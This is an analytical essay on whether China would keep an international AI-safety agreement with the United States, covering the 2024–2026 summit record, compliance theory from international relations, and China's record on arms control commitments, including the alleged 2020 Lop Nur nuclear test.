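# Whether China would keep an international AI agreement, and how to design one in light of the answer

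## What an AI agreement would ask of China, and what has been agreed so far

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. Since 2024 the two governments have talked on and off about limiting AI's dangers. Proposals for an international agreement now range from setting up a hotline for accidents to halting the training of stronger models. The more ambitious proposals work only if both countries keep to them. A common objection in Washington is that China's government would sign and then cheat, leaving the United States to hold back alone.

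The objection matters so much because each side's restraint depends on what it expects of the other. A government that trusts its rival to keep a limit can accept the same limit without giving up much, but one that expects cheating will refuse to sign, or will sign and prepare to cheat first. Distrust can therefore prevent an agreement that both sides would have kept. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in an article written after they declined to sign a declaration on military AI in February 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a newsletter summary of the article, Jin argued that rules on military AI are extremely hard to verify and that each state fears the other will free-ride. Jin called the result a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better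 by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

### Terms

A state complies with an agreement when its behaviour matches what the agreement requires, whatever the reason. A state that never wanted to do what an agreement bans complies just as fully as one that gives something up. An agreement's depth is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. Even perfect compliance with shallow agreements is weak evidence that a state would comply with deep ones.

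Participation means joining an agreement. At the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. China and the United States did not sign, but this broke no promise because they had made none.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its obligations. Some evidence comes from inspectors or shared data, and some from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's consent. Every monitoring system has a detection threshold, the smallest violation it can reliably identify. Negotiators worry most about breakout, a breach meant to gain a decisive advantage before the other side can respond. The response window is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which a response comes too late.

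Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a rule about "frontier" models covers different systems each year unless its drafters fix a threshold.

The consequences of non-compliance also depend on legal form. A treaty binds its parties under international law, and a serious breach by one can entitle the others to suspend their own obligations. A political statement records what leaders intend or believe, and a leader who ignores it suffers only damage to their reputation. A communication channel is only a means of contact, so a government that stays silent violates nothing unless a separate rule says when it must use the channel.

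### A ladder of possible obligations

The obligations under discussion differ enormously in how much they would constrain China. From shallowest to deepest, they are roughly these:

1. Incident notification. Each government would warn the other when one of its AI systems causes, or nearly causes, serious harm across borders. China would give up some secrecy and perhaps some face, but no capability.

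2. Human control of weapons decisions. A person would have to authorise the use of nuclear weapons or, in broader versions, any major military operation. This costs little as long as commanders want that control anyway. It would cost more if waiting for a human began to lose battles.

3. Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors. Governments would make developers guard their most hazardous models against theft and withhold models that could help terrorists or criminals to build a biological weapon, say. A strict version would hurt Chinese developers in particular, because many of them publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

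4. Testing rules. Developers would have to run agreed tests for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. China would lose some speed and, if foreigners saw the results, some information about what its models can do.

5. Compute limits. The parties would cap the size of training runs or the stock of advanced chips. This reaches the main input to AI progress directly. It also raises a question of counting, since Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad.

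6. A pause in frontier development. Developers would stop training models beyond the existing frontier, for a fixed time or until some safety condition held. China's Foreign Ministry rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026, according to 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese news site's relay of an Axios report.

The ladder is ordered by depth, but negotiators need not start at the bottom. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a different sequence to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei would begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments. A global alert system would follow, whereas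 Washington and Beijing have started with alerts.

The temptation to cheat also grows as an agreement becomes more restrictive. China would gain almost nothing by breaking a notification rule, but it could gain a great deal by breaking a pause while its rival kept it. Whether China would cheat therefore depends on what the agreement requires.

### What the two governments have agreed

Four meetings between the countries' presidents make up most of the record. None produced a treaty.

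| Meeting | Subject | Published text | Binding? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A sentence in each government's own readout | No | No agreed means |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Strategic stability and further dialogue | Separate accounts; no specific AI obligation reported | No | Nothing to check |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Separate, closely matching texts | No | Only whether the talks and the channel come about |
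| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | No agreed text; an oral American account | No | No agreed means |

US and Chinese officials held one session on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima on 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is on the second rung of the ladder, in its narrowest form. Its depth was close to zero, since neither government had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Outsiders could hardly verify it, because whether a person or a program makes the final decision depends on software and procedures inside a command system, which satellites cannot photograph.

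Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 mainly added a diplomatic frame. The two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). A Chinese academic assessment, Fudan University (2026), credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. American assessments were less positive. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals, and DigiChina's editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum of specialists.

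In the autumn, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's Commerce Ministry described their exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI safety therefore entered the relationship through trade talks run by economic officials rather than through arms control.

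After the summit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its own text. The texts agree in substance on a dialogue about risks and benefits, another exchange in the autumn, and a bilateral channel for incidents, but they differ in small ways. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes an "AI Dialogue" whose next exchange will occur "in November 2026". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so the scope is probably the same. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the new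 term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The two governments could also publish different accounts of an obligation.

The larger problem is that neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Nearly two months later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that kept quiet about a serious accident could argue that it had broken no commitment. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, and that seems right. On crisis communication, the two militaries agreed only to conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible".

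Expectations were somewhat higher for Shenzhen, where the presidents met on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue, which would include sharing methods for testing models and a direct line for serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

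The result was an understanding on military AI, which the public knows mainly through Bessent. He gave more than one version of it in a television interview the next day, which Reuters reported and AsiaOne carried as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Another is narrower and requires a human to be involved before any "major military operation" begins. The first would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not if a general had ordered the attack.

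The Chinese account contains neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI "always" under human control. It doesn't mention weapons or military decisions. China has separately said that weapon systems should remain under human control, so Bessent's account is plausible. But a commitment that only the US has described in public is a poor standard for judging China. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

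BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider result, an agreement to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This report deserves little weight because the phrase does not appear in Xinhua's readout. The same article also said the leaders agreed to maintain a tariff truce, but according to Reuters, a decision on the truce appeared to be waiting for their next meeting in December.

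The two governments' promise to hold a dialogue session in November was one of the few checkable promises in the September texts, but outsiders cannot tell whether they kept it. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate AI session, and by early December neither government appears to have published an outcome. The officials may have met on the margins of the summit, or the session may have been delayed.

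### How far behind China is

How much the upper rungs would cost China depends on where it stands, both in models and in the chips that train them.

Bessent told Axios in September that the United States was still the leader in AI, according to 观察者网, and said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Jin wrote that China was catching up rapidly in military AI, according to Geopolitechs' summary. Neither quantified the gap.

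There is a little more evidence about chips. AsiaOne reported that the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. The US Commerce Department had just moved to tighten the limits further, including those on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in their effort to build their own chips. He offered no measure and was defending American export controls at the time, so his remark is better read as a rough view of chip-making than as an estimate of AI capability.

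A country can be years behind in chips but much closer in models, because better training methods and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) also improve model quality. Distillation makes the follower partly dependent on the leader's progress.

What each side has to fear depends partly on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the best Chinese laboratory was six months behind and secretly carried on at its old pace while American developers paused. It would catch up in about six months. If secrecy cut its pace to a third, it would need eighteen months, or longer if it had relied on distilling American models that were no longer improving. China has more to fear, because the United States starts ahead and has better chips. An American violation would widen the existing lead, and a pause that both sides honoured would leave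 China second for as long as it lasted.

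## How to judge a state's record of keeping agreements

People arguing about whether China would keep an AI agreement usually cite promises it has kept or broken. A state of China's size has thousands of commitments, so examples of both are easy to find. The percentage it has kept predicts very little about the next agreement, for reasons that scholars of international law and politics have argued about since the early 1990s.

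### Why high compliance proves little

The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, replied that nobody had produced evidence for this and nobody could, because it is unclear what to count. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan throughout, and it is unclear how many respected borders would offset one invasion.

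Chayes and Chayes still thought it useful to assume that states tend to comply. Officials follow established rules by habit, and governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests in the first place. On this view, few breaches are calculated. Some arise because the treaty's wording is ambiguous, and others because a government can't deliver what it promised. A state that agrees to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, has to change what power stations and drivers do. Social and economic change also takes time. The remedies are therefore mild, such as clearer rules, technical help and more openness.

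Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that the good record could be misleading. They imagined a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States likewise choose which agreements to sign, and they mostly sign those that require what they already intend to do. This selection problem is why an agreement's depth matters so much when judging a state's record.

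Their evidence came largely from arms control. The limits in the first two American-Soviet agreements on strategic missiles took little restraint to keep. The first, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The second, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

Downs and colleagues also used a simple model to show why deeper agreements are harder to sustain. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each would gain by cheating on a mutual cut. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. As the cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the pattern applies wherever each side is tempted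 to exploit the other's restraint.

States sometimes break such agreements on purpose. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Ambiguity contributed to some disputes over the treaty, but the navies knew how much their ships weighed.

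Weak capacity explains a good deal of noncompliance when a government must change the behaviour of many private actors, while deliberate calculation explains more when the government itself would gain from a breach. An AI agreement could contain both sorts of obligation. Beijing can answer a hotline by itself, but a limit on training runs would also depend on companies.

### Whether treaties change behaviour

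If states only signed what they already intended to do, a signature would add nothing to a forecast of their behavior. The closest statistical test of whether signing matters concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

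Von Stein (2005) reanalysed the same data in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* and concluded that the treaty had little effect of its own. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The Fund encourages members to sign once they have removed their restrictions, so countries often signed after they had already reformed. Correcting for this selection cut the estimated effect to 13 points.

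In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answered that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and hold them to their word when they are later tempted to break it. Early reform might even be an effect of the treaty, if governments change their policies before staking their reputation on it. They also showed that von Stein's statistical method would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, the fall before signing shrank to about five points, and the treaty's effect came out close to Simmons's original estimate. Their argument about method is stronger than von Stein's, but the evidence concerns currency rules, which are very different from limits on weapons.

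The same problem is worse for nuclear weapons, because governments hide what they want. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. A further study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, went beyond these 13 by matching members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. Hidden ambitions could bias that comparison, but according to CSIS the bias would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

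A much broader review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), is less encouraging. It synthesised 224 studies and found consistent success only in trade and finance. But a treaty can fail to achieve its purpose even when its members comply. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

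China's signature on an AI agreement would therefore be some evidence of future restraint. It would be much stronger evidence if the agreement required China to do something it visibly wasn't doing already.

### One country, several records

In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), Johnston, a China specialist at Harvard, challenged the idea that a country has a single record. He was answering the claim, by then common in both American parties, that China rejects a US-led "rules-based order". He argued that there is no single order, only separate ones for territory, arms control, trade, the environment, political rights and other matters, and that their norms can conflict. For example, China invokes non-interference to resist the protection of civil liberties.

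By this account, China strongly supports sovereignty and the United Nations, and gives the least support to rules on how states treat their own people politically. Its support for trade rules lies in between. China's official tariffs fell substantially after it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), but its protection of intellectual property remained weak and its regulation opaque. In a companion article, *China in a World of Orders*, Johnston also argues for judging China's actions field by field.

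A government can praise the UN while breaking a convention negotiated there, so support for an order doesn't establish compliance with a particular promise. Johnston's comparisons are also mostly with 1997, a low baseline, and they stop in 2019. Neither objection undermines the central point. A forecast needs cases that resemble the obligation in question, so China's conduct in tariff disputes is weak evidence of whether it would report an AI accident. A limit on chips would be harder to classify because it would be both an economic rule and a security rule.

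### Five questions for every case

Finding cases that resemble a proposed obligation means looking at what each one demanded and how it turned out.

1. How deep was the obligation? The test is what the state was doing before it joined and what it had to change. Keeping a shallow promise proves little. Breaking one is more damaging, because the state went back on its word to avoid a small cost.

2. Could others have seen a breach? Other states can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, so decades without a report of one are good evidence that nobody has carried one out. Decades without a report of secret laboratory work are much weaker evidence.

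3. What was at stake? The most informative cases are those in which a state could have gained a lot by cheating and had a fair chance of escaping punishment. If it complied anyway, that is the best evidence for trust that a record can provide.

4. Who broke it? A central government that orders a violation reveals its intentions. A local government or company that evades the rules reveals how much control the centre has. The harm to other countries may be the same, but a government that lacked control might accept help, and one that planned the breach will not. Governments can also hide behind companies, so it matters what officials knew and whether they could have stopped it.

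5. What happened after discovery? A state may stop, pay compensation, deny everything or leave the agreement. A quick correction suggests that detection gives others some leverage.

Past commitments that match the proposed AI obligation in depth, visibility and stakes deserve the most weight, but there may be only a handful. If a hypothetical state had broken three of ten such commitments, the obvious forecast would be a 30% chance that it breaks the next one. With so few cases, though, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%, so the forecast should be a wide range. An analyst would then move that range up or down to account for changes such as better monitoring or greater gains from cheating.

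### Breaches nobody has found

A record contains only the violations that somebody discovered. In another invented example, a state has made 100 commitments and is known to have broken 20 of them. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, the true number is 40:

true share of broken commitments = known share ÷ share of breaches detected = 20% ÷ 50% = 40%

Suppose a state has made 100 commitments and outsiders have caught it breaking 20. If outsiders catch half of all breaches, the state has actually broken 40, including 20 of the 80 commitments that look clean. This estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. If outsiders caught 90% of breaches, the true share of broken commitments would be about 22%, and if they caught only a quarter, it would be 80%.

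Nobody knows the detection rate. Defectors and opened archives give hints, usually decades late. False accusations inflate the estimate of breaches. If five of the 20 known breaches were really misunderstandings, the estimate would drop from 40% to 30%. Detection also varies between countries. A second state with the same 20 known breaches, but with a press, courts and a legislature that exposed 80% of them, would have broken only 25 commitments. Comparisons between China and the United States therefore call for caution, because secrets are harder to keep in the United States. However, American intelligence agencies also look very hard for Chinese violations.

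### What the United States has done

China's record means little without a comparison to other great powers. If they break similar promises about as often, then China's status as a great power explains its broken promises better than anything specific to China does.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and it never paid reparations. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991. The central government had acted on a matter it considered vital, and discovery of the breach did not change its conduct because no one could make it comply.

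A trade case shows a quieter way to escape a ruling, which is to argue that the rules are inadequate. On 30 January 2026 a WTO panel upheld a Chinese complaint about American tax credits for clean energy. It found that the credits discriminated against imports and were prohibited subsidies, and it rejected the American defence that they protected public morals. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the measures by 1 October, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The US trade representative's office responded that WTO rules could not deal with China's excess industrial capacity (USTR, 2026).

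On 24 February the United States appealed a WTO ruling against it to the organization's Appellate Body, which has no members. On the same day it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal by 130 countries to begin filling the vacancies (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The appeal sent the ruling into a "legal void" (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States thereby avoided a final judgment that it would have had to obey.

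Two other American decisions often appear on lists of broken promises but should be counted separately. In one, the United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed this. Using a withdrawal clause violates no legal obligation, as Chayes and Chayes point out, though it may weaken the wider system the treaty belongs to.

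The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a less clear case. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while international inspectors were still confirming that Iran complied, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024). The Trump administration argued that the deal restricted Iran too little. Iran kept to its limits at first, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. The deal was a political commitment with no withdrawal clause, but the Security Council had endorsed it, so lawyers disagree about whether the American withdrawal broke international law. Either way, Iran lost the sanctions relief it had been promised for accepting the limits.

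Even specialists can confuse leaving a treaty with cheating on it. Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in 1937, after giving notice and lawfully leaving the naval treaty at the end of 1936. Downs and colleagues still list the ship among Japan's naval violations because it was 95% heavier than announced.

For an AI agreement, the chance that China would cheat in secret and the chance that it would leave openly need separate estimates. Better monitoring helps against secret cheating, but an open departure is already visible. A state can also do something in between, as Russia did with New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, but said it would still respect the limits on warheads. Wasil and colleagues note that the lack of verification then made it hard to confirm whether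 Russia was respecting them.

### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet Union broke two major arms control treaties, one where satellites could see the violation and one where they could not.

The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union first built some radars as much as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not react. The next radar, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers blamed the earlier lack of reaction for that choice. The United States found the site by satellite in 1983. The Soviet government said at first that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

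The United States also tested the limits of the 1972 missile agreement. It put opaque shelters over missile silos during construction work in the agreement's early years, although both sides had promised not to obstruct satellite monitoring. A later treaty settled the dispute by banning such shelters.

The biological weapons programme was far worse. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its secret work, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Strong evidence came only in 1989, when a senior scientist defected. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme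 in 1992.

This history also weakens an argument in *On Compliance*. Chayes and Chayes wrote that, apart from Krasnoyarsk, all the violations Washington accused Moscow of each year were open to dispute. But Washington was right about one of them, biological weapons, which shows that a charge may be true even when outsiders cannot settle it.

The Soviet leadership kept a large biological weapons programme going for more than 15 years under a treaty that banned it. The work fitted inside buildings that could pass for civilian laboratories, and it was more valuable when a rival held back. A secret training run during an AI pause could share both features, so the Soviet programme is a closer precedent for compliance with a pause than most of the agreements that states have kept.

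## China's record on weapons and cyber commitments

Nobody has shown that China ran a secret weapons programme on the Soviet scale while a treaty banned it. Most of the charges against China are smaller, and they come mainly from the US government, which is China's rival and publishes little of its evidence.

### The American compliance reports

Each year the U.S. State Department reports to Congress on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. The latest public edition appears to be *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. The department uses "violation" only when it has determined that a state broke a binding agreement, and "concern" when it has reason for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain.

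The 2025 edition records concerns about China over biological weapons and nuclear testing, but no finding that it committed a violation. The chapter on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) assesses Burma, North Korea, Iran and Syria but not China, and the chapter on missile exports names no offender. The lack of findings against China is only weak evidence of good behaviour, because the department puts some findings in secret annexes.

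Critics have complained for years that these reports reveal little. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists reviewed the 2020 edition. They found that its discussion of Chinese nuclear testing contained no evidence and no direct accusation, only a statement that Washington "cannot rule out" activity inconsistent with China's moratorium. A government could write that about almost any closed site. The analysts also suspected the first Trump administration of using the report to justify leaving treaties. Their criticism is a good reason to give vague wording little weight, but it doesn't show that the charges are false.

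### Nuclear help to Pakistan

China did not join the NPT until March 1992. In the early 1980s it gave Pakistan a bomb design and, according to the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. This probably did more to spread nuclear weapons than anything else China has done, but it broke no treaty that China had joined.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states build a bomb, and forbids all members to supply specialised nuclear equipment to plants that international inspectors cannot visit. In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state-owned company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a part used in uranium centrifuges, to the Pakistani laboratory that made bomb fuel. On most readings, the sale breached the treaty. Chinese officials said the government had not known of it, and the US government decided it lacked the evidence to disprove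 this. It imposed no sanctions after China promised in May 1996 not to help nuclear plants outside international inspection.

No comparably serious sale has come to light since. China has kept building power reactors in Pakistan, and inspectors visit them. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary club of exporters. The group's rules bar new reactor sales to countries that keep some of their nuclear plants closed to inspectors, as Pakistan does. China argued that an older contract exempted two further reactors, and the United States disagreed. That dispute is over how to interpret an exemption, and the reactors are a much less dangerous export than the magnets.

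### Missile exports

China's missile pledges are political commitments rather than treaties. They refer to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries with no means of verification. The regime's strictest controls apply to missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China isn't a member.

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. China promised in writing in February 1992 to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the United States lifted the sanctions a month later. Before the end of the year, American intelligence agencies were reporting deliveries to Pakistan of parts for the M-11, a short-range missile. The United States imposed new sanctions in August 1993, and China made a second pledge in October 1994. By 2000 the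 United States had formally concluded that Chinese companies had supplied missile technology to Pakistan and Iran. It waived the penalties in exchange for a third, broader pledge that China would not help any country in any way to develop ballistic missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons.

Beijing gave two replies in the 1990s. First, it said the M-11 fell short of the regime's limits, which was arguable because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. The 1994 pledge closed that gap by referring to a missile's inherent capability. Second, Beijing pointed to American conduct. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush had approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which Beijing regarded as a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales. The M-11 deliveries came soon afterwards and may have been retaliation, but breaking an unrelated promise in retaliation would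 still be a breach.

*U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reported the State Department's finding that China had failed to keep its third pledge. In 2021 the department sanctioned three Chinese entities for transfers to Iran, North Korea and Syria, but gave no details. In 2023 and 2024 it penalised several more for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. These later cases mostly involve materials, machine tools and components rather than whole missiles, and some of the sellers are private traders. Chinese officials have had the legal power to stop such sales since 2002, when China published export controls on missile technology.

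### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspections. When China joined in 1997, it declared a small past chemical weapons programme, which it said it had dismantled, and inspectors have visited its declared sites many times. The United States still has doubts about China's research into drugs and toxins that affect the body as chemical weapons do. Hernández and Quinn reported that the State Department could not decide whether this research was consistent with the convention. American diplomats raised the subject again at the convention's annual meeting in November 2024.

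The charge that China violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is more serious. The State Department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It lists ricin, botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularaemia among the agents that China reportedly turned into weapons. China joined the convention in 1984, so if the American dates are right, it ran a banned programme for several years and never admitted it. China says that it has never had biological weapons.

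The public evidence is thin. The department names two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, but dates production there to before 1972, when China was under no obligation. It also says China signed the convention that year, but the rival government in Taiwan was the one that signed. The department says it doesn't have enough information to determine whether China destroyed the old programme, which leaves China to prove that the programme no longer exists.

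The department points to recent toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes with "potential" uses in weapons. The convention allows research for protective purposes, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its sponsors' intent. China has filed the convention's voluntary annual declarations every year since 1989, which is more than many members do. These declarations mention neither the two sites nor the marine toxin research that the department says Chinese institutions carry out. In its 2025 report, the department expresses only a "concern". Hernández and Quinn, summarizing the 2022 edition, wrote more strongly that China had failed to comply.

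### The alleged nuclear test of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, US Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons, with one test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

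China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and neither has the United States. The treaty will enter into force only when all 44 countries on a list have ratified it, and nine have yet to do so. As a signatory, China still has a legal duty not to act against the treaty's object and purpose, as Deep Cuts, a group of arms control specialists, explains in a brief on the testing moratorium. China has also declared its own moratorium on testing.

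There is still some room for legal argument about what counts as a test. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR (2026) that the treaty does not define an explosion. It allows "subcritical" experiments, in which weapon components explode without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and all the nuclear powers carry these out or are thought to. But Deep Cuts and Liang both describe a common understanding among the negotiators that the treaty bans any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw, a senior American critic of the treaty, has acknowledged that the five main nuclear powers all accepted this. Rodgers and Bermudez therefore seem to go too far when they write, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, that countries have no agreed definition of a test.

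#### The evidence

The American case, as far as it is public, rests on one faint seismic signal. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich time from the area of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 450 miles away, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). On 17 February Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Six days later, in remarks carried by AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026), Yeaw called it "a probable explosion" and put its yield at about 10 tons, roughly 1/1,500 that of the Hiroshima bomb.

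That estimate assumes that the device sat directly in hard rock. DiNanno had said that China hid its tests by "decoupling", which means exploding a device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Both could be true of different tests, but if China muffled this one, the real yield was larger:

true yield = apparent yield × muffling factor

Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which put the decoupling factor at 20 to 40 in rock and at most 70 in salt. An explosion that appeared to be 10 tons would then have been 200 to 400 tons in rock, or up to 700 in salt. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock. Long tunnels muffle explosions less than round caverns do. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*,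 gives a factor of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in such spaces, which would make the yield 50 to 100 tons.

The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, runs more than 300 stations around the world. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said the system had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 that looked like a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed this (CTBTO 2026). He added that the system can detect tests of about 500 tons or more. After Washington named the exact minute, Floyd said the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause from these data alone.

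The coordinates in Floyd's second statement put the two events almost 60 kilometres apart. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) places both more than 100 kilometres from the old test site. Neither estimate fits well with a single blast at Lop Nur, although estimated locations for such weak signals can be badly wrong.

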